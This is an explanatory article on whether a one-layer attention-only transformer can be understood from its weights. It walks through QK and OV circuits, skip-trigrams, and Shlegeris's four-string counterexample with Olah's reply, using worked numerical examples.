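# Can a one-layer transformer be understood from its weights?

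## What does a one-layer transformer compute?

A transformer is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word or word-piece that might come next. The largest language models are transformers with dozens of layers. Researchers train one-layer transformers mainly to study them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, claimed that one can read the behaviour of the simplest kind of one-layer transformer from its weights (the numbers that training fixes) without running it. In 2023 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that this is false for reasonable definitions of "understanding".

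Hardly anyone uses one-layer language models for practical work, but they are a test case for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computation a trained network performs, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer a compiled program. Elhage and colleagues began with the simplest models in the hope of finding patterns that carry over to larger ones such as GPT-3, which has 96 layers. A way of reading weights is unlikely to work on 96 layers if it fails on one. Even a method that works on one layer may not work on deeper models, because their layers also act on each other's output.

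### One prediction from start to finish

Take the text "keep it in", and ask what comes next.

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary, usually words or pieces of words. In the models that Elhage and colleagues trained, "Ralph" with a space in front of it can be a single token, while the same name at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". Those models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson trained a more recent one-layer model, with a vocabulary of 4,096, for *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). It is a useful example below because its dimensions are small enough to count. This section treats each word of "keep it in" as one token. The model makes a prediction at every position in the text, but only the one at the last position,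 where the current token is "in", matters here.

The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, from a table called the embedding matrix, $W_E$. The vector has 256 entries in the 2026 model and 768 in most of the 2021 ones. No single entry means anything by itself, because one could rotate the whole vector space, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get exactly the same predictions.

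This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running total that the model keeps at each position. Each later component computes something from the total and adds the result to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes each layer of a large model this way, as two additions to the stream, one from attention and one from the block of neurons that follows it. With only one layer, the final vector at "in" is the embedding of "in" plus whatever that layer adds.

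Up to this point the vector at "in" carries no information about "keep" or "it". Attention heads supply that, and they are the only part of the model that moves information between positions. A head consists of four matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Write $x_i$ for the vector at the current position and $x_j$ for the vector at some position no later than it. In column-vector notation, and with the scaling that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, include, the head computes

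$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

The left-hand formula computes a score for each available position. The head turns the current position's vector into a "query" and each available position's vector into a "key", then takes the dot product of the query with each key, which is large when the two point the same way. Queries and keys are short vectors, commonly with $d_{\text{head}} = 64$ entries, so the dot product is divided by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. The middle formula, the softmax, exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, giving positive attention weights that add to one. The right-hand formula takes a "value" vector from each position, averages these vectors using the attention weights, and converts the average into a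 vector the head can add to the residual stream.

Suppose that, at the token "in", one head gives scores of 3, 0 and 0 to "keep", "it" and "in". Exponentiating the scores gives 20.1, 1 and 1, which sum to 22.1. Dividing by their sum gives attention weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. We say that "in" attends mostly to "keep".

This arithmetic doesn't depend on word order unless the model represents position. Without this, "it keep in" would give the same prediction as "keep it in". Elhage and colleagues add a fixed pattern of sine waves to the vectors just before computing queries and keys, so position affects where a head attends but never enters the residual stream. The 2026 model adds a similar pattern to the residual stream, right after the embedding.

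The last step multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, to produce one score, a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose attending fully to "keep" would add 4 to the logit of "mind", and attending to "it" or "in" would add nothing. The head then adds 0.91 × 4, or about 3.6. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, this makes "mind" nearly forty times as likely relative to any token whose logit the head doesn't change.

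Models have several heads, and their outputs add. The usual textbook presentation hides this. It stacks the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies by one large output matrix, which is faster on a computer, but Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting the large matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same answer as a sum. The unembedding is linear too, so every head makes its own separate contribution to each logit. Here is the example again with a second head and a vocabulary of three tokens (the numbers are invented):

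| Contribution to the logit of | "the" | "Paris" | "mind" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding of "in", straight to the unembedding | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Head 1, attending mostly to "keep" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Head 2, attending mostly to "in" | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total logit | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Probability after softmax | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.61 |

Without the two heads, "the" would have had a probability of 0.84 and "mind" 0.04.

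A head can also promote the same token it attends to. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* gives the prompt "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor", where a head at the final "Doctor" attends to "Smith" and raises its logit.

Trained models are less tidy than either example. Turner, Wu and Batson follow their model as it completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the current token is "IN" and the right answer is "E". They split the logits into contributions from the current token and its position, from attention, and from the neurons. The first contribution is largest for "Mrs", the second for "ely" and the third for "ATION". "E" has the highest total because it is the only continuation that gets a fairly high score from all three.

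### What an MLP layer adds

Those neurons belong to the other half of a standard transformer layer. After attention comes an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"; Ferrando and many others say "feedforward network"), which works on each position separately. It computes

$$m(x) = W_{\text{out}}\; g(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

and adds the result to the residual stream. The function $g$ acts on one number at a time, and each number that comes out of it is the activation of one neuron. The 2026 model uses the simplest common choice, ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The function discussed in the 2021 paper, GeLU, is a smoother relative.

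The bend in $g$ can make it hard to divide a neuron's effect among its inputs. For example, a neuron might receive 1 if a head has brought over information about "keep", another 1 if the current token is "in", and a constant −1.5. If both are present, its input and activation are both 0.5. If only one is present, its input is −0.5 and its activation is zero. If each unit of activation adds 4 to the logit of "mind", then "keep" and "in" together add 2 through this neuron, but either alone adds nothing, so there is no good way to say how much of the 2 is due to "keep". The softmax in an attention head is also nonlinear, but once the attention weights are fixed, the rest of the head's computation is just multiplication and addition.

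MLP layers also hold most of the numbers. In a model of width $d$, the attention matrices of all heads together usually contain $4d^2$ entries. An MLP layer typically has $4d$ neurons, and so $8d^2$ entries in its two matrices, which is where the usual figure of two thirds comes from. In the 2026 model, with a width of 256, four heads and 1,024 neurons, this works out at about 262,000 weights for attention and 524,000 for the MLP layer. The embedding and unembedding matrices bring the total to 2.9 million. (In a model this small the vocabulary tables dwarf everything else, so the two-thirds figure applies only to what lies between them.)

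Elhage and colleagues nevertheless left MLP layers out of their main analysis, an omission they call a major weakness of the work. They did so partly because attention heads raised problems that had not come up in earlier work on image-recognition networks, and studying heads alone kept the mathematics clean. They had also tried to interpret the neurons but made little progress, because they could seldom form a good hypothesis about what a given neuron responded to. This was difficult even though the equations are not hard to write down. In a one-layer model, a neuron's input is a sum of contributions from the current token and from each head, and its effect on the logits is linear.

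Their two other omissions matter much less. One is the bias, a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input, like the −1.5 above. A bias can always be replaced by an ordinary weight on an extra entry in the residual stream that equals 1. Ferrando and colleagues note that several newer model families, including Llama, have dropped biases altogether.

Layer normalization is a bit more awkward. It rescales a vector to a standard size before a component uses it, by subtracting the mean of the entries, dividing by their standard deviation, then multiplying and shifting by learned constants. Every step except the division is a fixed operation that one can merge into the neighbouring matrices. The divisor depends on the vector. Before the first attention layer, this is not a problem if the stream holds only token embeddings, since one can normalize the whole embedding table in advance. Before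 the unembedding, all the contributions at a given position share the same divisor, so they still add up and keep their proportions, but their absolute size varies from one text to the next. Turner, Wu and Batson avoided the issue by training their model without normalization or biases.

### Weights, activations and reading

Every number in the example is either a weight or an activation. Weights, also called parameters, are the entries of $W_E$, $W_U$, the four matrices of each head and the two matrices of the MLP layer. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every text. Activations are what the model computes for a particular text, such as the residual vectors, the queries and keys, the scores, the neuron activations and the logits. Attention weights, despite their name, are also activations. For example, the 0.91 on "keep" exists only while the model processes "keep it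 in".

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. The comparison fails in one respect, mentioned in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Programmers write source code and then compile it, whereas training produces the weights directly from an objective, so a neural network has no source code to recover.

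Running a model on texts and recording its activations is often the easier way to learn something about it, and it explains particular cases well. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) contrasts this with global analysis, which would describe the model's circuits without being tied to any one example. In the paper's view, the most ambitious version of the field requires global analysis. One reason to want it, given in Olah's earlier essay, is that there are far too many possible inputs to try. Even the tiny 2026 model, with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a context of 1,024, has around $10^{3699}$ possible full-length inputs. It has 2.9 million weights, which is a lot to read but possible to list in full.

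Reading the weights means multiplying matrices, without using any text, until the product's inputs and outputs are both things a person recognizes. The 4 in the example comes from multiplying the embedding of "keep" by $W_V$, then $W_O$, then $W_U$, and looking up the entry for "mind". The rest of the sentence doesn't affect the result. Olah treats attention-only transformers as a special case because their products can begin and end at tokens. With an MLP layer, some products begin or end at a neuron, and somebody has to find out what the neuron stands for.

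The score of 3 is nearly as easy to get, because it depends only on the pair "in" and "keep" and, in most models, their positions. But the attention weight of 0.91 depends on the scores of all the tokens in the context. If "it" is replaced by a word that also scores 3, the attention weight on "keep" drops to about 0.49, although the 3 and the 4 read from the model's weights for "keep" stay the same.

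## What was claimed to be readable from its weights?

The 3 and the 4 for "keep" are each one entry in a very large table that anyone with the weights can compute. Elhage and colleagues claimed that one can rewrite an attention-only one-layer model entirely in terms of such tables. One table covers pairs of neighbouring tokens, and each attention head adds two more. Their contribution was to use this algebra, which they didn't present as new, to read trained models.

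### From no layers to one

The derivation starts with a model that has no layers at all. It embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it. Write the token at position $i$ as a vector $t_i$ with one entry for each item in the vocabulary, all zero except for a 1 at the token itself. Multiplying $t_i$ by $W_E$ picks out that token's embedding, so

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i .$$

The product $W_U W_E$ has a row and a column for every token. Its entry for "Barack" and "Obama" is the logit of "Obama" when the current token is "Barack". The model has no access to any earlier token, so the best it can do is learn how often each token follows any given token. This makes $W_U W_E$ a table of bigrams (pairs of neighbouring tokens). Ideally each entry would be the logarithm of a probability, because the final softmax exponentiates the logits, turning log-probabilities back into probabilities.

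A trained model can only approximate this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and vectors of 768 entries, the table has 2.5 billion entries, but the two matrices that produce it hold only 77 million numbers. *Paying Attention to Facts* (Wong, 2025) expresses this limit as a bound on the table's rank, which can't exceed the width of the residual stream. Every column is therefore a mixture of the same 768 columns. Despite the name "unembedding", $W_U$ should not undo $W_E$, because the model would then always predict a repeat of the current token.

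Now add a layer of attention heads. The final vector at position $i$ is the embedding plus the output of every head. Putting the formula for a head into this sum and multiplying by $W_U$ gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\bigl(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\bigr)\, t_j .$$

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It is the same as turning $a(1+b)c$ into $ac + abc$, where $a$ is the unembedding, $c$ is the embedding, the 1 stands for the residual stream passing the layer unchanged, and $b$ stands for the heads. A product with one factor per stage becomes a sum with one term per path from the input tokens to the logits. A model with twelve heads has thirteen paths, one through each head and one that bypasses them all.

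One of these paths is again the bigram table, but in a one-layer model it no longer has to match the bigram frequencies by itself. The heads also predict part of them, so the table only has to learn the rest. Elhage and colleagues found that the table often helps with pairs that no general rule of grammar would predict, like "Barack" and "Obama".

### Two tables for each head

The matrix in brackets, $W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E$, is the head's OV circuit. It also has a row and a column for every token. The column for "keep" lists what full attention to "keep" would add to each logit, including the 4 for "mind".

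The attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ depend on a different matrix. Substituting the embeddings into the formula for the attention score gives

$$s^h_{ij} = \frac{t_i^{\top}\bigl(W_E^{\top} W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h W_E\bigr)\, t_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

The matrix in brackets is the QK circuit. Because $t_i$ and $t_j$ each contain a single 1, the multiplication selects one entry, in the row for the current token and the column for the earlier one. For "in" and "keep", this entry gives the score of 3 after the division.

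Queries and keys no longer appear in the formula. Only the product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affects the model, so changing both matrices would not change any prediction if their product stayed the same. The same is true of $W_O$ and $W_V$. The expanded matrices are meant for reading the model, since they are far too large to run it efficiently.

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 paper, explains in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that a head performs two computations. The QK circuit determines how much information to move from each position, and the OV circuit determines what information to move. So if two positions give "keep" the same attention weight, the head adds the same amounts to the logits at both positions from attending to "keep", even if the current tokens differ.

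One entry from each table together form a skip-trigram, a pattern written "A … B → C", where A is an earlier token, B is the current token, and C is a possible next token. For "keep … in → mind", the QK entry measures how strongly "in" attends to "keep", and the OV entry measures how much attending to "keep" raises the model's score for "mind". The pattern is called a "skip" trigram because any number of tokens can lie between A and B. C must come directly after B because the model predicts only the next token. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe a one-layer attention-only transformer as an ensemble of one bigram model and several skip-trigram models.

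A head's attention weights must add to one, so it has to attend to something even when none of its patterns applies. The *Explainer & Glossary* describes a common solution, in which the head can attend to a special token that some models put at the start of every text. If the value vector at that token is small, the head adds almost nothing to the logits.

The claim covers attention-only models because the expansion can't continue past the neurons of an MLP layer, whose activation function is nonlinear. One can still multiply out the paths into a neuron, such as $W_{\text{in}} W_O^h W_V^h W_E$ from a token that head $h$ attends to.

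### Freezing the attention pattern

The long formula for the logits is nonlinear in the tokens, because the attention weights also depend on the tokens, through a softmax. Elhage and colleagues justify studying the two circuits separately with a thought experiment in which the model runs on a text twice. Every attention weight is recorded in the first run, and the second run uses those recorded values instead of letting the heads compute them. With the attention weights fixed in this way, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

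For "keep it in" and the head from the earlier example, the calculation at "in" becomes

$$\text{bigram}(\text{in}) + 0.91\,\text{OV}(\text{keep}) + 0.045\,\text{OV}(\text{it}) + 0.045\,\text{OV}(\text{in}),$$

where each name stands for a column of a table. Other heads would add similar terms. With the attention weights frozen, replacing "it" by "them" would change exactly one term for this head, and nobody would need to know the rest of the sentence to say by how much.

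The argument is less informative about where the heads attend, because the frozen attention weights apply to only one text. For a new text, they have to be recomputed using the QK circuit and the softmax. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that each attention weight depends on the whole context.

Several researchers had criticised treating attention weights as a measure of how much each token matters to the output. An attention pattern by itself can mislead in deeper models, because a later head can build on the output of an earlier one. This can't happen with one layer, so in the formula, a token's contribution through a head is exactly its attention weight multiplied by its OV column.

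### What the trained models contained

The models in the 2021 paper mostly have twelve heads with 64 entries per query and key, and take up to 2,048 tokens as input. To inspect a head, Elhage and colleagues chose an earlier token and listed its largest entries in each table. The largest QK entries show which current tokens attend to it most strongly, and the largest OV entries show which next tokens it promotes most. They chose the earlier tokens in their published examples because they found them interesting, but also released longer lists that they had not selected by hand.

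Most of the behavior claimed to be readable from the weights was copying. In a typical head, the OV circuit makes a token raise its own logit and, to a lesser extent, those of similar tokens. The QK circuit makes each position attend mainly to tokens that could plausibly come next. Together, they make the head repeat earlier words, mostly where they fit after the current word.

Some of the copying reflects the tokenizer more than the language. Some heads partly specialize in words like "Ralph", which the tokenizer splits only when no space comes before them. At the fragment "R", these heads attend to the whole-word token and make "alph" more likely as the next token.

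This is about as close as one layer gets to the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it, which works even on random sequences. To do this, the head has to recognize a position by the token before it, but in a one-layer model a position's key carries information only about its own token and its place in the text. The "Ralph" heads avoid this limit because the whole word happens to be a single token.

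Other entries come from the mixture of text in the training data. After "lambda" has appeared, a dollar sign and backslash promote "lambda" again, as in the code for the Greek letter in LaTeX, a typesetting language. After "nbsp", the characters ">&" promote "nbsp" again, which is part of the HTML code for a non-breaking space. The tokenizer also merges runs of spaces, so a single token can show how far a line of code is indented. Some entries look like noise to a reader who doesn't know the subject, such as "Israel … K → nes", which comes from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing a puzzling skip-trigram into a search engine and looking at the suggested completions.

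### Counting the copying heads

To measure how much of a model is devoted to copying, which individual examples can't show, Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of each OV circuit. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ only scales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. An OV circuit maps tokens to logits over the same vocabulary, so a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. The combination might be plural words or different capitalizations of one word. A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones.

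The OV circuit is a product $AB$, where $A = W_U W_O$ has 64 columns and $B = W_V W_E$ has 64 rows. The nonzero eigenvalues of $AB$ are the same as those of $BA$, which is only 64 by 64, so they take little computation to find.

By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads were significantly copying, which agreed with inspecting the tables by eye. But positive eigenvalues do not guarantee that every token promotes itself. Here is a small counterexample with invented numbers, for a vocabulary of two tokens:

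$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both positive, yet the second token lowers its own logit by 1. Eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal, here 3, so positive eigenvalues show only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues give essentially this warning. They also examined the diagonal directly and counted how often a random token raises its own logit more than any other. These checks pointed the same way, but none seemed a fully satisfactory definition of copying. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than the tokens themselves.

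I think the 10 of 12 figure is good evidence that copying dominates this model's OV circuits. It doesn't measure how much copying happens on real text, because that also depends on where the heads attend.

A few heads attend mainly by position. One in the 2021 paper attends to the current token or the one before it, more or less regardless of what those tokens are. This is possible because the model represents position with sine waves. Moving one place along the text rotates the wave pattern by a fixed amount, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can include a matching rotation that makes the attention score highest at a particular distance.

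The token-by-token QK table doesn't show this behaviour. If $p_i$ is the position vector at position $i$, each score is a dot product between something computed from $W_E t_i + p_i$ and something computed from $W_E t_j + p_j$. Multiplying this out gives four terms, and the QK table contains only the token-token term. The other three involve position and must be computed separately, though they are also fixed products of weights. Elhage and colleagues left them out of their main equations because there were several competing ways to represent position.

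### "Keep in bay"

The tables also predict mistakes. Suppose a head helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It needs to attend to "keep" from "in" and from "at", and attention to "keep" needs to raise both "mind" and "bay". Nothing in the head connects "in" with "mind" in particular. With invented attention weights of 0.9 from "in" and 0.6 from "at", and OV entries of 4 for "mind" and 5 for "bay", the head adds the following amounts:

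| Text so far | "mind" | "bay" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "keep … in" | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| "keep … at" | 2.4 | 3.0 |

The head gives its largest boost to "keep … in bay". Elhage and colleagues call such unwanted patterns bugs and found them very common, although they chose their published examples partly for being interesting.

In general, the head's effect has the form $f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$, where $a$ is the earlier token, $b$ the current one and $c$ the possible next one. ($f_1$ also depends on the rest of the text, but this doesn't affect the argument.) For a fixed $a$, the two rows of the table above are multiples of each other, so the product of the two wanted entries (3.6 × 3.0 = 10.8) must equal the product of the two unwanted ones (4.5 × 2.4 = 10.8). A head that raises both wanted phrases therefore cannot leave either unwanted one at zero.

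A table that stored a separate number for every skip-trigram would not have this constraint, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 it would need 125 trillion numbers. A head's two tables have 5 billion entries between them, and these cannot all be set independently. Wong notes that the rank of each table is at most the head size, which is 64 here, so 6.4 million numbers are enough to generate all 2.5 billion entries of one table.

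Other parts of the model can reduce these errors. The bigram table can lower the probability of "bay" after "in", but it does so whether or not "keep" has appeared. A second head could handle "keep … at bay" separately, but that head could have been used for something else. Elhage and colleagues think that sharing one head probably still benefits the model overall. They did not measure how much the bugs reduce prediction accuracy.

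The bugs are still some of the best evidence for reading weights. Someone testing the model without looking at its weights might notice "keep it in bay" but not know what caused it. The tables show the cause, and a reader can also use them to predict that the model will boost "keep it at mind".

### "Contextualized and understandable"

Elhage and colleagues concluded that they had put the model in a form where "all parameters are contextualized and understandable". "Contextualized" means that each number relates things a person recognizes. For example, an entry of the OV circuit connects "keep" to "mind", whereas an entry of $W_V$ connects one coordinate of the residual stream to one coordinate of a value vector, and neither coordinate means anything alone. The "parameters" are therefore the entries of the expanded tables, and the numbers that training set are as opaque as before.

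In the same passage, Elhage and colleagues conceded that interpretation is far from trivial. One expanded matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. A twelve-head model has 25 such matrices, including the bigram table, which makes some 62 billion entries from roughly 79 million weights. They compared the result to opening the Chinese room, from John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules without knowing the language, and finding "a giant pile of cards". They claimed to understand the model the way one understands a giant linear regression, and hoped that some way of decomposing the matrices would make them easier to summarize.

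Expansion still greatly increases the number of weights. Turner, Wu and Batson replaced the neurons in their 2026 model with a larger set of more interpretable units and then expanded it, which took it from 2.9 million weights to about 331 million.

Elhage and colleagues named other difficulties besides size. Attention scores are not comparable between different current tokens, and no way of rescaling them is obviously right. A head may also have a weight of zero for some pattern because another head already attends to the same token and does the same job, so the zero doesn't mean that the pattern is missing from the model.

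Even a single head can divide a job in a way that misleads a reader. Wong constructs one that stores where three people were born and where they live. Each text has two tokens, a name and then "born_in" or "lives_in", and the head always gives half its attention to each. This is its OV circuit, with the attended tokens down the side:

| Attended token | "Malaysia" | "Singapore" |
| --- | --- | --- |
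| "Astrid" | 0 | 0 |
| "Bernard" | 0 | 4 |
| "Colin" | 4 | 0 |
| "born_in" | 0 | 2 |
| "lives_in" | 2 | 0 |

For "Colin born_in", the head adds 2 to "Malaysia" and 1 to "Singapore", correctly favoring Malaysia. For "Astrid born_in", it adds 0 to "Malaysia" and 1 to "Singapore", correctly favoring Singapore. The head gets all six facts right, although the row for "Astrid" is empty, so the skip-trigram "Astrid … born_in → Singapore" has a value of zero. It gets her birthplace right because "born_in" promotes "Singapore" on its own, and that decides the answer unless the name adds more to another country.

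## Is a one-layer attention model really a set of skip-trigrams?

Wong's head always splits its attention evenly between two tokens. In a trained model the split changes from text to text, and Shlegeris's objection is based on this variation. He had taken the 2021 paper to mean that one can rewrite the attention layer as a list of skip-trigrams, each adding a fixed amount to some logit whenever its two tokens appear. He accepted the claim about bigrams but argued that the claim about skip-trigrams is mathematically false, because a one-layer transformer can solve problems that no such list can.

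### Four strings

His example is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model sees the first three letters and has to predict the fourth, which is T after A and C or after B and D, and F otherwise. No single letter helps, because A, B, C and D each appear in one string ending in T and one ending in F. The current token is always Q, so the bigram table can't help either.

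To prove that no list of skip-trigrams works, let $a$ be 1 if the first letter is A and 0 if it is B, and let $c$ be 1 if the second letter is C and 0 if it is D. Take everything that the skip-trigrams and the bigram table add to the logit of T, and subtract everything they add to the logit of F. The result always has the form $\alpha a + \beta c + \gamma$. Here $\gamma$ is the difference for B and D, $\alpha$ is the change from replacing B with A, and $\beta$ is the change from replacing D with C. The model is right when the result is positive for T and negative for F:

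$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ACQT:}&\quad \alpha + \beta + \gamma > 0 &\qquad \text{ADQF:}&\quad \alpha + \gamma < 0\\
\text{BDQT:}&\quad \gamma > 0 &\qquad \text{BCQF:}&\quad \beta + \gamma < 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two inequalities on the left gives $\alpha + \beta + 2\gamma > 0$, but adding the two on the right gives $\alpha + \beta + 2\gamma < 0$, so all four can't hold. Letting the skip-trigrams depend on position doesn't help, since each letter appears in only one position. A list of skip-trigrams can get three of the four strings right, but only by giving the wrong letter a higher probability on the fourth. If the four strings are equally common, the lowest average training loss the list can reach is that of a coin flip.

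A transformer with one layer and two heads can get all four right. Shlegeris's version uses attention scores of plus and minus 100,000, which make attention all or nothing. Smaller invented numbers also work. These are the scores each letter gets from Q, and what full attention to it would add to the logits:

| Letter | Head 1: score | Head 1: effect | Head 2: score | Head 2: effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
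| A | 0 | none | 10 | none |
| B | 10 | none | 0 | none |
| C | 5 | +4 to T | 5 | +4 to F |
| D | 5 | +4 to F | 5 | +4 to T |
| Q | 0 | none | 0 | none |

On ACQ, head 1 has scores of 0, 5 and 0. Their exponentials are 1, 148.4 and 1, so C gets 148.4/150.4, or 0.987, of the attention, and the head adds 3.95 to T. On BCQ, the scores are 10, 5 and 0. The exponential of 10 is about 22,026, so C's share falls to 0.007 and the head adds almost nothing. C's entries are the same in both cases, but on BCQ nearly all the attention goes to B. Head 2 has the opposite pattern and works only when the first letter is B.

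| Text | Head 1's attention (1st letter, 2nd letter, Q) | Head 2's attention (1st letter, 2nd letter, Q) | Added to T | Added to F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACQ | 0.007, 0.987, 0.007 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.000 | 3.95 | 0.03 |
| ADQ | 0.007, 0.987, 0.007 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.000 | 0.03 | 3.95 |
| BCQ | 0.993, 0.007, 0.000 | 0.007, 0.987, 0.007 | 0.03 | 3.95 |
| BDQ | 0.993, 0.007, 0.000 | 0.007, 0.987, 0.007 | 3.95 | 0.03 |

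In every row, the right letter ends up about fifty times as likely as the wrong one. Adding up the skip-trigrams for C doesn't show whether T or F is more likely, because C promotes T in one head and F in the other by the same amount. The first letter determines which of these two effects matters, without directly changing any logit.

### Why competition matters

The softmax causes this. A head that attends more to one token has to attend less to the others, which is also why the attention on "keep" fell from 0.91 to 0.49 in the earlier example.

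One head would not have been enough here. Write $v_j$ for what full attention to letter $j$ adds to T minus what it adds to F, and $b$ for the bigram table's contribution to the same difference. With a single head, T beats F when

$$b + \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} > 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \sum_j e^{s_j}(v_j + b) > 0 .$$

The second form comes from multiplying by the denominator, which is always positive. It is a sum with one term per letter, so the four inequalities rule it out as before. Two heads have different denominators, and multiplying by both produces terms that depend on pairs of letters, which the puzzle requires. In general, $H$ heads can produce terms that depend on $H$ letters at once.

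A skip-quadgram, which has two earlier tokens instead of one, could store "A, C … Q → T" and solve the puzzle directly. But Shlegeris argues that for any fixed pattern length, a one-layer model with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can do some other task that patterns of that length can't describe.

Counting is a simple example. Suppose the text is a row of $m$ letters, each A or B, followed by Q, and the model must predict T if the number of A's is even and F if it is odd. If a pattern ignores even one of the letters, changing that letter flips the answer but leaves the pattern's contribution the same. A sum of such patterns therefore favours T by the same total amount over the even texts as over the odd texts, so it cannot favour T in every even text and F in every odd one. A one-layer model with $m$ heads can solve the task. Each head gives A a different score, so its attention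 to Q changes at a different rate as the number of A's grows, and some weighted sum of these $m$ curves, plus a constant, changes sign with every additional A.

*Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre, 2024) proves a more general result. A one-layer attention-only model of width $d$, with $H$ heads of size $d_{\text{head}}$, can store at least $Hd_{\text{head}} + d$ arbitrary pairings of a whole text with a next token, and the texts can have any length. For the 2021 models, with 12 heads of size 64 and a width of 768, this comes to 1,536 pairings. The best earlier guarantee, $H(d_{\text{head}}-1)+1$, would give 757, and it held only for limited contexts. When Dana and colleagues trained small models on two-token texts with a vocabulary of 50, the number stored grew in proportion to the number of heads and to the square of their size, considerably faster than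 the guarantee. A real model processes vastly more than 1,536 different texts, so it can't treat them all as special cases, but the architecture allows it to treat some of them that way.

Shin and Matzinger (2025) built a single layer by hand in which attention performs this kind of logic. They call this quite counter-intuitive. The usual view is that the MLP layer performs the logic and attention only gathers the inputs.

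### What the reply conceded

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, replied that he thinks of Shlegeris's example as skip-trigrams competing with each other. He uses "skip-trigram" to describe a pair of entries in the QK and OV tables, with the softmax determining what happens when several patterns apply.

Olah compared this to proteins. A table can list how strongly one protein binds to another. If a third protein binds more strongly, it blocks the first. The table is still correct, but anyone using it has to remember that blocking can happen. Olah also thought that Shlegeris had read the paper as making a stronger claim than it was meant to make. The paper does use the phrase "independent skip-trigram models", but "independent" there describes the attention heads, whose outputs add, and not the skip-trigrams within a head. Olah had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention, but he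 conceded that he hadn't realized this could produce the behavior in the example.

Nobody in the exchange disputed the proof, so the only remaining question is what "an ensemble of skip-trigrams" means. Shlegeris thought the most reasonable meaning was a logistic regression whose inputs record which tokens are present, and a one-layer attention-only model isn't one. The phrase could also mean two tables per head whose entries pass through a softmax. Every one-layer attention-only model fits that definition, because it only restates the model's formula.

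The wording does affect what a reader can expect from the tables, though. In Olah's sense, the tables are complete, and a reader can work out any prediction from them by putting a text through the formula, but not by simply adding up skip-trigrams. The 2021 paper's comparison with a giant linear regression suggests that adding them up would work, but the comparison holds only while the attention weights are frozen. Olah and Shlegeris separately disagree about whether complete tables amount to understanding, with Shlegeris setting a higher bar.

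Nanda agreed that one-layer models clearly do more than skip-trigrams, though he wasn't sure how much this would matter in practice. He listed several other things he presumed they do.

Some of these behaviors only require the tables to account for position. A phrase like "keep … in mind" becomes less likely as the gap grows, so a head should attend less to a distant "keep". Another head might attend to the previous token almost regardless of the current one. This would help with a token such as "'t", where it matters whether "can" or "don" came before. Both behaviors fit a list of skip-trigrams that records distances.

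Nanda's other suggestions depend on tokens competing for attention. One pattern may switch off another when both apply, as B does to C in head 1. Heads with the same OV entry for a word A can also respond differently when A is repeated. Suppose that only A and the special token at the start of the text matter. If A scores 10 and the start token 0, a single A gets 99.995% of the attention, so a second A makes almost no difference. If A scores 0 and the start token 5, one A gets 0.67%, two get 1.33% between them, and ten get 6.3%, so the total attention to A grows almost in proportion to the number of times it appears.

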